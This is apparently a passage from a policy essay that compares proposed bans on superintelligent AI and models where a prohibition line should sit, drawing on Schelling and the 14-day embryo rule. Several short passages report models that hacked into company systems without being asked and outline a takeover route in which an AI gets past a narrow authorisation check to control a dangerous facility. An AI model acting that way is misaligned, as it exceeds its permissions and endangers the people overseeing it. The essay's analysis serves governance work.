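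Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, some 20 times the ceiling. Nobody claims that GPT-4 could destroy humanity. The drafters set the limit far below the level they fear, in units an inspector can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also acknowledges that better development methods could make the agreement less effective and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

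### Three systems, five texts

Three AI systems show how much these criteria differ. The first is a chess engine that plays better than any human. The second is a leading model of late 2026. It breaks into well-defended test networks and helps prove theorems, but its research falls short of what Epoch AI expects of its employees. The third is a group of a thousand AI agents run by one company. Each agent performs like a competent professional, and none matches the best expert at anything, but they divide up work and cooperate.

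| Text | Chess engine | Late-2026 frontier model | Thousand cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | allowed | allowed | allowed, unless the group counts as one system and outperforms everyone |
| Aguirre's three properties | allowed | disputable, depends on how much autonomy is "high" | disputable, depends on whether the group's intelligence counts |
| US bill, human-performance test | allowed | depends on which humans | depends on which humans and on what counts as one system |
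| US bill, precursor traits | allowed | banned, by the sponsors' own account | banned if any agent shows one trait |
| UK bill, ControlAI's draft | allowed | probably allowed to run, but not to improve at hacking | depends on the threat to the state |
| Draft international agreement | allowed, perhaps with monitoring | training a new one banned | allowed if the underlying model's training stayed under the ceiling |

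The proposals all agree about the chess engine, but it is an easy test of their wording. The last entry in that column is odd because the treaty's officials would monitor any game program trained with as much computation as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which published estimates put at about 10^23 operations. The treaty is the only proposal under which a harmless game engine would be monitored, because it is the only one that doesn't consider what a system can do.

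The texts differ most on the frontier model. It isn't close to the Statement's line, since human freelancers still did better than the best model on most projects in the Remote Labor Index. Aguirre's criterion is harder to apply. The model is general and surpasses most people at many tasks, so the result depends on its autonomy. Agents that work for hours on a software task but need help on half of the longer ones are partly autonomous. The model might or might not meet the American bill's human-performance test.

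The model would fall under the ban because of its precursor traits. Schlangen quotes the sponsors' press release, which claims that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. The UK draft also counts hacking as a precursor skill, but it would treat the same model differently. The company could keep running the model unless the courts found that it could already do serious damage to national security, but it could not deliberately train a successor that hacked better.

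The thousand agents are the hardest case because comparing a system with humans requires knowing where the system begins and ends, which most of the texts take for granted. If each agent is a system, none of them outperforms the best expert, and a line at peak human ability doesn't apply. If the group is one system, it might do in a week what a large company does in a year, which is the collective superintelligence that Bostrom described. The Statement does not define a system. Aguirre's cap on running AI could apply to a group, but at 10^20 operations a second it is very high. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so reaching the cap would take about 100,000 of them, or 100 for each of the thousand agents.

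The British wording handles this case best. It concerns what a system can do to the authorities, which is a sensible test for a thousand agents, and the result depends on whether they process invoices or break into government networks. The wording would work less well if a hundred companies each ran ten agents and the agents started to cooperate. The draft makes it an offence to operate a superintelligence intentionally, and perhaps no one would be doing so intentionally in that situation.

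Under the treaty, the company could run any number of copies of a model that complied with the training ceiling. With the methods of 2025, a thousand copies of such a model would probably not have been equivalent to a thousand competent professionals. The drafters worry that better methods could change this.

### The case that the bills go too far

Marcus is an awkward critic for supporters of the American bill, because he wants Congress to regulate AI. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an agency for it, and he is open to a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. But he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he thinks would guarantee that the United States fell behind. He also calls the proposal naive about the difficulties of benchmarking and warns that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He was responding to the summary of 3 September,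 so the change from "match or exceed" to "exceed" may answer a little of his criticism, but not the complaint about benchmarking, because the hypothetical regulator with 115 tasks would have the same trouble under either wording.

The sponsors can partly answer the charge that the ban is "unilateral". Roll Call reports that the bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders urged President Trump to discuss limits with China's leader, Xi Jinping. But the domestic ban wouldn't wait for such an agreement. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to this, but he answers that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it largely leaves open what happens if other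 countries refuse to adopt them.

Marcus would replace the permanent ban with Aguirre's conditional wording, because a standard to meet gives companies a reason to do safety research. The Statement's prohibition ends when its conditions are met, and the treaty's title refers only to "premature" creation, but the American ban on superintelligence would end only if Congress repealed it. Companies could still do safety research under a permanent ban, but they would have less to gain.

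Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls banning advances in AI a profound mistake and argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. AlphaFold would remain legal under all five texts. How much the American bill would hold back medicine depends on whether breakthroughs come from specialised systems like AlphaFold or from the general models it would stop, which neither side has settled.

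Schlangen's criticism in Reason is more specific and more damaging, because it implies that the bill outlaws current models if its sponsors are right about what those models can do. A company could face criminal penalties without intending harm, since they also cover reckless violations and run to 20 years in prison in some cases. METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't clearly amount to a "greatly" accelerated pace, but Schlangen notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

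One defence of the bill against this is that a press release isn't a statute. A court might read "automate the process" as automating all of AI research, which current agents can't do because people still choose the questions. The hacking trait is much harder to interpret narrowly, because models broke into company systems in July without being asked. The other defence is that the sponsors do want to stop today's most advanced systems, as the pause shows. In that case, the bill's name is misleading, and a voter who supports banning machines smarter than any human would be surprised to learn that possessing a model already on sale could be a crime.

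### Refusing the bill, and accepting a vague one

The British government has endorsed neither the ban nor the view that it is needless. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that it won't support Sobel's bill but has not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks. Ministers had already been cautious. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence, that its possibility must be taken seriously, and that existing rules already regulate AI. Without the government's support, the bill has little chance. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that these very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time.

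The government's position is closer to the bill than it looks, because ControlAI's definition also concerns damage to national security. A narrower law could still test whether a system can defeat the authorities, without imposing life sentences for improving precursor skills.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he did not endorse their proposed ban because he wants a more measured approach. Several employees of leading AI companies did endorse it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change for the foreseeable future because he thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

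Supporters who think like this have a reason to accept an imprecise definition for now. A campaign has to establish that there should be a limit, and lawyers can work out exactly where it lies later. Both bills follow this approach to some extent. The American one would give the rule-making to a department with a board of scientific advisers. The British draft leaves much of the detail to regulations and requires ministers to review the threats they have in mind and the evidence for each precaution at least every six months. AI's abilities change within months, so fixing a technical definition in a statute could well be worse than accepting an imprecise one.

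The argument is strong for an open letter but weaker for a criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and a developer facing 20 years in prison will want to know before training a system which humans it must exceed, and on which tasks. Even some people sympathetic to the campaign think its advocates should be able to name the thresholds and precursor capabilities they want to prohibit. They find it easier to argue with people who want to stop AI at its current level of ability. That position is more drastic than a ban on superintelligence, but it is clear what it would prohibit.

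## What should decide where a prohibition line sits

The load at which a bridge would collapse and the weight limit it should have are separate questions. If engineers' best estimate of the collapse load is 60 tonnes, they might set the limit at 20, because the estimate could be wrong, some lorries weigh more than their drivers think, and nobody can undo a collapse.

Where AI becomes dangerous and where a prohibition line should sit are separate questions, but people who argue about banning superintelligence often merge them. Supporters of a ban reason that the line belongs at the human level because danger begins there, while critics call that line arbitrary because nothing special happens at that level. Neither conclusion follows. The line could belong well below peak human ability even if danger began exactly there. The human level could also be a useful place to stop if danger rose smoothly,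 much as 20 percent is for enriched uranium.

### What moves a line up or down

Expected harm, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, is the most obvious criterion. Regulators in other industries sometimes set explicit limits based on it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the US aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, this criterion gives a different line for each kind of harm. A system might become too dangerous at hacking while still weaker than the best human hackers, but no level of chess skill would make it too dangerous.

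One reason to draw the line low is that a government can later raise a limit that proves too strict, but may not get the chance to lower one that proves too loose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that humanity could probably survive wars, misuse and economic upheaval caused by AI, but not a system able to disempower it permanently. It therefore proposes halting development before AI can automate AI research, since the feedback might then produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Delay also does irreversible harm, because some patients will die waiting for drugs that more advanced AI could have helped develop.

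That loss counts as a forgone benefit, which is a reason to draw the line higher or to word it so that it exempts specialised tools. It is also hard to quantify. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. That wouldn't work well for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

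A line also has to be measurable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. This requirement favours quantities such as operations, days or percentages, even where they are only loosely connected to harm.

Overshoot, the distance by which a new system passes a line before anyone measures it, is another reason to draw the line low and to use criteria that a regulator can apply before training starts. A developer can calculate in advance how much computing power a training run will use, but can't be sure what the resulting system will be able to do. The sudden rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that a new system can be much more capable than expected.

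Finally, the people bound by a line have to agree on it. A limit that experts consider slightly misplaced but every government understands may work better than an ideal one that governments interpret differently.

### The best line when nobody knows where danger begins

A simple model shows how the first few criteria combine. Let L be the highest ability the rule permits, measured relative to the best human, so L = 0 matches that person and L = −1 is one unit below. A unit could be roughly the distance between a competent professional and the best person in the field.

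Danger begins at some unknown level of ability, T. In the model, T follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on peak human ability, the assumption most favourable to treating the human level as the boundary. The standard deviation, s, measures the uncertainty in T, and about two thirds of the probability lies within one s of the centre.

Raising the line by one unit brings a benefit b, and passing T costs C. If F(L) is the probability that T lies below L, the best line is the one that minimises

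C·F(L) − b·L.

Raising the line slightly adds benefit at the rate b and expected harm at the rate C·f(L), where f is the height of the bell curve. The two rates are equal when C·f(L) = b. This happens once on each side of the curve. On the lower side, where f is rising, the solution is the best line. On the upper side it is the worst place to stop, because most of the risk has been taken and most of the benefit is still to come. Solving for the lower point gives

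L = −s × √(2 ln(C / (b·s·√(2π)))).

If s = 1 and C/b = 10, meaning that the disaster would do as much harm as ten units of progress would do good, the fraction is 10/2.507 = 3.99. Its natural logarithm is 1.38, and the square root of twice that is 1.66.

| Uncertainty s | Stakes C/b | Best line, in units below peak human ability | Chance that danger begins below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.66 | 4.8% |
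| 1 | 100 | 2.72 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.46 | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.07% |

Drawing the line at peak human ability would leave a 50 percent chance of disaster in every row. With s = 1 and stakes of 100, the expected loss would be 50b, compared with about 3b at the best line. So even if danger centres on the human level, the line should sit below it, and how far below depends on the stakes and the uncertainty.

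Uncertainty about where the danger lies usually affects the line more than the stakes do. Multiplying the stakes by ten, from 100 to 1,000, lowers the line by about three quarters of a unit. With stakes of 100, cutting the uncertainty to a quarter of its value raises the line by almost two units. People who disagree about how bad a disaster would be may therefore want fairly similar lines. Research that locates the danger more precisely could justify permitting much more AI.

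Setting the line too high can be much worse than setting it too low. With s = 1 and stakes of 100, setting it one unit too high doubles the expected loss, while setting it one unit too low adds only 22 percent.

The rule then has to allow for overshoot. If every new system lands half a unit above the line, the written line should be half a unit lower, which moves it from 0.80 to 1.30 units below peak human ability in the last row of the table. Unpredictable overshoot lowers the line further because it adds to the uncertainty about T. If overshoot averages half a unit with a standard deviation of half a unit, the line in the same row falls to 2.13 units below. Regulators who know almost exactly where danger begins therefore gain little from that knowledge if developers can't predict how capable their next system will be.

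In a field where AI already performs like a competent professional, a line 1.66 units below the best human would forbid systems that exist today. The draft treaty has much the same effect, because its ceiling of 10^24 operations is below what it took to train some openly available models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. Its drafters chose a conservative limit for reasons similar to those in the model, namely that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that too high a limit would be disastrous.

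### What the model leaves out

The model includes the benefit lost to a prohibition line only once, but people lose that benefit every year the line stands. If a unit of ability is worth b a year and the line lasts ten years, the loss is ten times as large. Stakes then fall from 100 to 10, and the best line rises from 2.72 to 1.66 units below peak human ability. A pause also gives researchers time to reduce s, which raises the best line too. Both effects are reasons to start with a low line and review it rather than fix it permanently.

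Unequal compliance can be more damaging. If there is a probability q that somebody outside the rule passes the danger point anyway, obeying the rule prevents the disaster only in the remaining cases, so C shrinks to (1 − q)C. With s = 1 and stakes of 100, a q of 90 percent raises the best line to 1.66 units below peak human ability. Once q exceeds about 97.5 percent, the equation has no solution, and the country that complies gives up benefits for almost no reduction in risk. The treaty's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They think a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

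The calculation also assumes an upper bound on benefits. Without it, benefits would grow without limit while the loss from disaster stayed at C. With s = 1 and stakes of 10, permitting systems more than about 7.9 units above peak human ability would then look better than any line, even though disaster would be practically certain. That is absurd if the disaster is extinction, since nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

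The shape of the curve matters when the stakes are high, and nobody has data on its extremes. Replacing the normal distribution with a logistic one, which has the same standard deviation of 1 but gives extreme values more weight, moves the best line from 2.72 to 2.86 units below peak human ability at stakes of 100, and from 3.46 to 4.14 units below at stakes of 1,000.

The model's largest simplification is that it assumes a single danger point on a single scale. People lose the ability to judge, stop and compete with AI at different levels, and in some cases those levels depend more on access or on how fast people respond than on ability. If the evidence puts the centre of T below peak human ability, for instance at the level of the ordinary employees who do the reviewing, the best line moves down by the same distance. The numbers in the table are therefore not a sound basis for a statute,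 but the reasons for leaving a margin hold under most changes to the model.

### Why a conspicuous line can be the best one

The model narrows the line to a region, but a law has to set it at a specific point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling explained how people settle on one. He asked a group of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was best in itself, but both stood out, so each person expected the other to make the same choices.

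Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. Two enemies who can't negotiate can both observe a rule of "no gas", while a rule of "some gas" would leave them to guess how much, where and against whom. He also argued that although small nuclear weapons need not do much more damage than conventional ones, the distinction was useful because a strong tradition had led everyone to expect it. Once one side crosses such a line, neither side has an obvious next place to stop.

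An arbitrary line has two advantages if it stands out, as zero does. People can settle on it without a long argument about where it should be, and it is harder to erode. If the limit is 37, somebody will propose 38 because it is almost as good, whereas the first exception to a limit of zero is plainly an exception.

Setting a prohibition line too high adds much more expected loss than setting it somewhat too low. A government can therefore move the line from the calculated optimum to a conspicuous point somewhat below it with little added loss. With s = 1 and stakes of 100, moving it up to peak human ability instead multiplies the expected loss by about 16.

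"No AI that outperforms every human" is memorable, but two governments that agree on "human level" could have different people in mind, whereas Schelling's respondents chose the same station. If each government chose one of the five reference points at random, they would match only a fifth of the time. "Nothing more capable than today's best system" is easier to identify, and so is a round number such as 10^25 operations. "No AI research without people" is in between, because most people would understand it but companies would dispute how much human involvement counts.

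### Fourteen days

The limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is a good precedent for a line of this kind, because it was partly arbitrary, became law, and lasted. In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee recommended that scientists be allowed to experiment on embryos only under licence and only up to the 14th day after fertilisation (Hansard, 1984).

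The committee had to decide whether to limit embryo research before it could choose a limit. Warnock (1985) writes in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* that some people wanted to ask when life begins, or whether an embryo is a person. She thought these looked like questions of fact but were about how people ought to treat embryos. Others argued that research was acceptable because an embryo feels no pain. She replied that this argument would let a scientist keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. The majority concluded that the benefits justified research, but only at the earliest stage.

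Biology gave some support for choosing day 14. A structure called the primitive streak appears at about that time, and scientists take it to show that the embryo will become one individual rather than twins. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the committee also considered the capacity for pain, but did not believe that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. Warnock called the judgement "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive".

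Mary Warnock chose to limit human embryo research by a number of days rather than a stage of development because a law has to be certain, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her practical reason that "everyone can count up to 14" and keep records. She hoped for a rule that everyone would consent to, even if some regretted it as too lax and others as too strict. Parliament enacted the rule in 1990, and the Act stops research earlier if the primitive streak appears before day 14.

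The limit is still in force in Britain in December 2026, and many other countries have adopted it. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) credits its success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has fostered. The limit was also easy to obey for its first quarter of a century in law, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for 14 days. When the committee chose the limit, nobody could keep one alive for more than five or six days. Two teams, at Cambridge and Rockefeller University, first reached day 14 in 2016, when they destroyed the embryos.

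Pressure to move the 14-day limit on embryo research came once scientists could grow embryos for that long. The International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day limit on 26 May 2021, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). It replaced the number with case-by-case review. In 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, recommended extending the legal limit to 28 days, as reported in BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. A comment in *Nature*, excerpted in Briefly's *Human embryo research*, proposes a visible marker for the 28-day limit, the closing of the tube that becomes the central nervous system, so the new limit, like the old one, would be a round number tied to a biological event.

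Opponents of extending the 14-day limit on embryo research argue that work on embryos between 7 and 14 days old has barely begun. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* notes that an extension would also make Britain's rule differ from that of countries that keep the present limit. Scientists can build structures from stem cells that partly resemble embryos but are not embryos, and the Nuffield Council asks whether it is consistent to allow research on these structures that the law forbids on embryos. A ban on AI could face the same difficulty if it covered only single systems and developers built groups of them.

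Three features that helped the 14-day rule are missing for AI. The rule uses a fixed unit, the day, whereas a given amount of computing produces a more capable system every year. Embryos age predictably, so researchers don't pass the limit by accident, but AI developers could. And the committee set its limit well ahead of the science, when obeying it required no sacrifice from researchers, while a limit on frontier AI would apply to companies that have already invested enormous sums. The precedent supports a clear number with a good reason behind it, but it also suggests that such a number is easiest to adopt early.

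### Four kinds of criterion

A law could use any of four yardsticks, and each one is weak where another is strong.

| Criterion | What an inspector must establish | When the answer is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | whether the system beats the chosen people at the chosen tasks | after training | people and tasks are open to dispute, and winning need not be dangerous |
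| Dangerous ability | whether the system can do a named harmful thing | during or after training | tests can miss an ability, and the list can omit a danger |
| Computing power | how many operations the training uses | before training | the same number buys more ability every year |
| Estimated risk | how likely and how severe the harm would be | after an analysis of threats and defences | estimates are unreliable and easy to bias |

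Koessler and colleagues compare the last three. They call computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out systems that need closer examination. The European Union's AI Act uses it this way, imposing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues' reasoning counts against the draft treaty, which uses the same kind of threshold to impose a ban. The treaty's defenders can reply that computing power is the only criterion an inspector could verify in a rival country, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

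Better algorithms quickly weaken a limit on training compute. If they make training three times as efficient each year, then in three years 10^24 operations will accomplish what takes 2.7 × 10^25 now, and a regulator would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to keep it equally strict. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

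Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on limits on ability, because ability is closer to harm and still fairly easy to test. They think limits on risk are better in principle, since a dangerous ability does little harm if nobody misuses it or if defences are good. But estimates of risk are too uncertain to decide anything by themselves, so they recommend using them to help set the ability limit. A company or regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how AI could lead to the harm, and use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high.

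For example, suppose that ten groups a year seriously try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that one succeeds in a given year is about 1 in 10,000. If a government decides that AI may add at most another 1 in 10,000, the limit is a system that doubles each group's chance.

In the laboratory trial with novices, the estimated improvement from AI was 1.4 times, with a plausible range up to 2.62. If progress on those tasks translated directly into a weapon-maker's chance of success, which is doubtful, the best estimate would be under the limit and the top of the range above it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, argues that a safety limit should use the cautious end of the range, a standard the mid-2025 models would have failed on that assumption.

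Jackson and colleagues add that many methods produce lower bounds on risk, because analysts can model only some of the ways harm could happen. Most methods also treat the steps of an attack as independent, though a system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If AI gives a 50 percent chance of success at each of an attack's four steps, the chance of overall success is about 6 percent if the steps are independent, but it approaches 50 percent if the same systems tend to succeed or fail at all four.

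This complicates a safeguard that Koessler and colleagues suggest. Companies have a reason to produce low estimates, so a regulator could ask different experts to judge separate steps without seeing the overall estimate. Multiplying their answers as if the steps were independent could make that estimate far too low, even if every expert is honest.

Past outcomes can't settle the matter, because the catastrophes being estimated have not happened. Even perfect estimates would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. This 100,000-fold range partly reflects how much activity each rule covers, but it still leaves a great deal for politics to decide.

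Comparison with humans does badly on most of these criteria. Like ability tests, it comes late, and it is no more closely tied to harm than they are. People can also dispute which humans to use. Its advantage is that the public understands it, but that matters more for winning support for a ban than for deciding whether a particular system violates the ban.

### The case for no fixed line

Some people would not draw a line at all. In Luuk's account of a fast AI catastrophe, a superintelligent agent must exist, have or quickly acquire the necessary knowledge, use it to gain control of something dangerous, and then misuse that control. A limit on ability blocks only the first of these conditions. In one route he describes, a "disaster waiting to happen", a dangerous facility already sits behind a single narrow authorisation check. Protecting it means improving the check, however capable the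 systems that might try to get past it. Luuk's remedies, such as giving each system only the access it needs, apply at every level of ability.

A fixed number also gives people a reason to stop just short of it. A company could train a model with 9.9 × 10^23 operations, or divide one dangerous project into two permitted ones. The evidence changes too, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that analysts should update their estimates when something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. Case-by-case review would allow such updates, as the stem cell society's does.

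The outcome of case-by-case review depends on who does it and when. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that a risk was acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. Companies that release powerful systems already accept some level of risk, so without a public line they choose a private one. Review also depends on people being able to judge what a system can do. As AI improves, people become less able to judge work that no procedure can check, while a count of operations stays just as easy to verify.

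Other industries often combine the two approaches. Above one level, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. In a middle range below that level, operators must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics call this standard vague. The Warnock committee also combined the two approaches. Before day 14, each project needed its own licence, and the applicant had to show that the research was scientifically valid and could not be done without human embryos. After day 14, keeping the embryo alive was a crime, whatever the benefits of the research.
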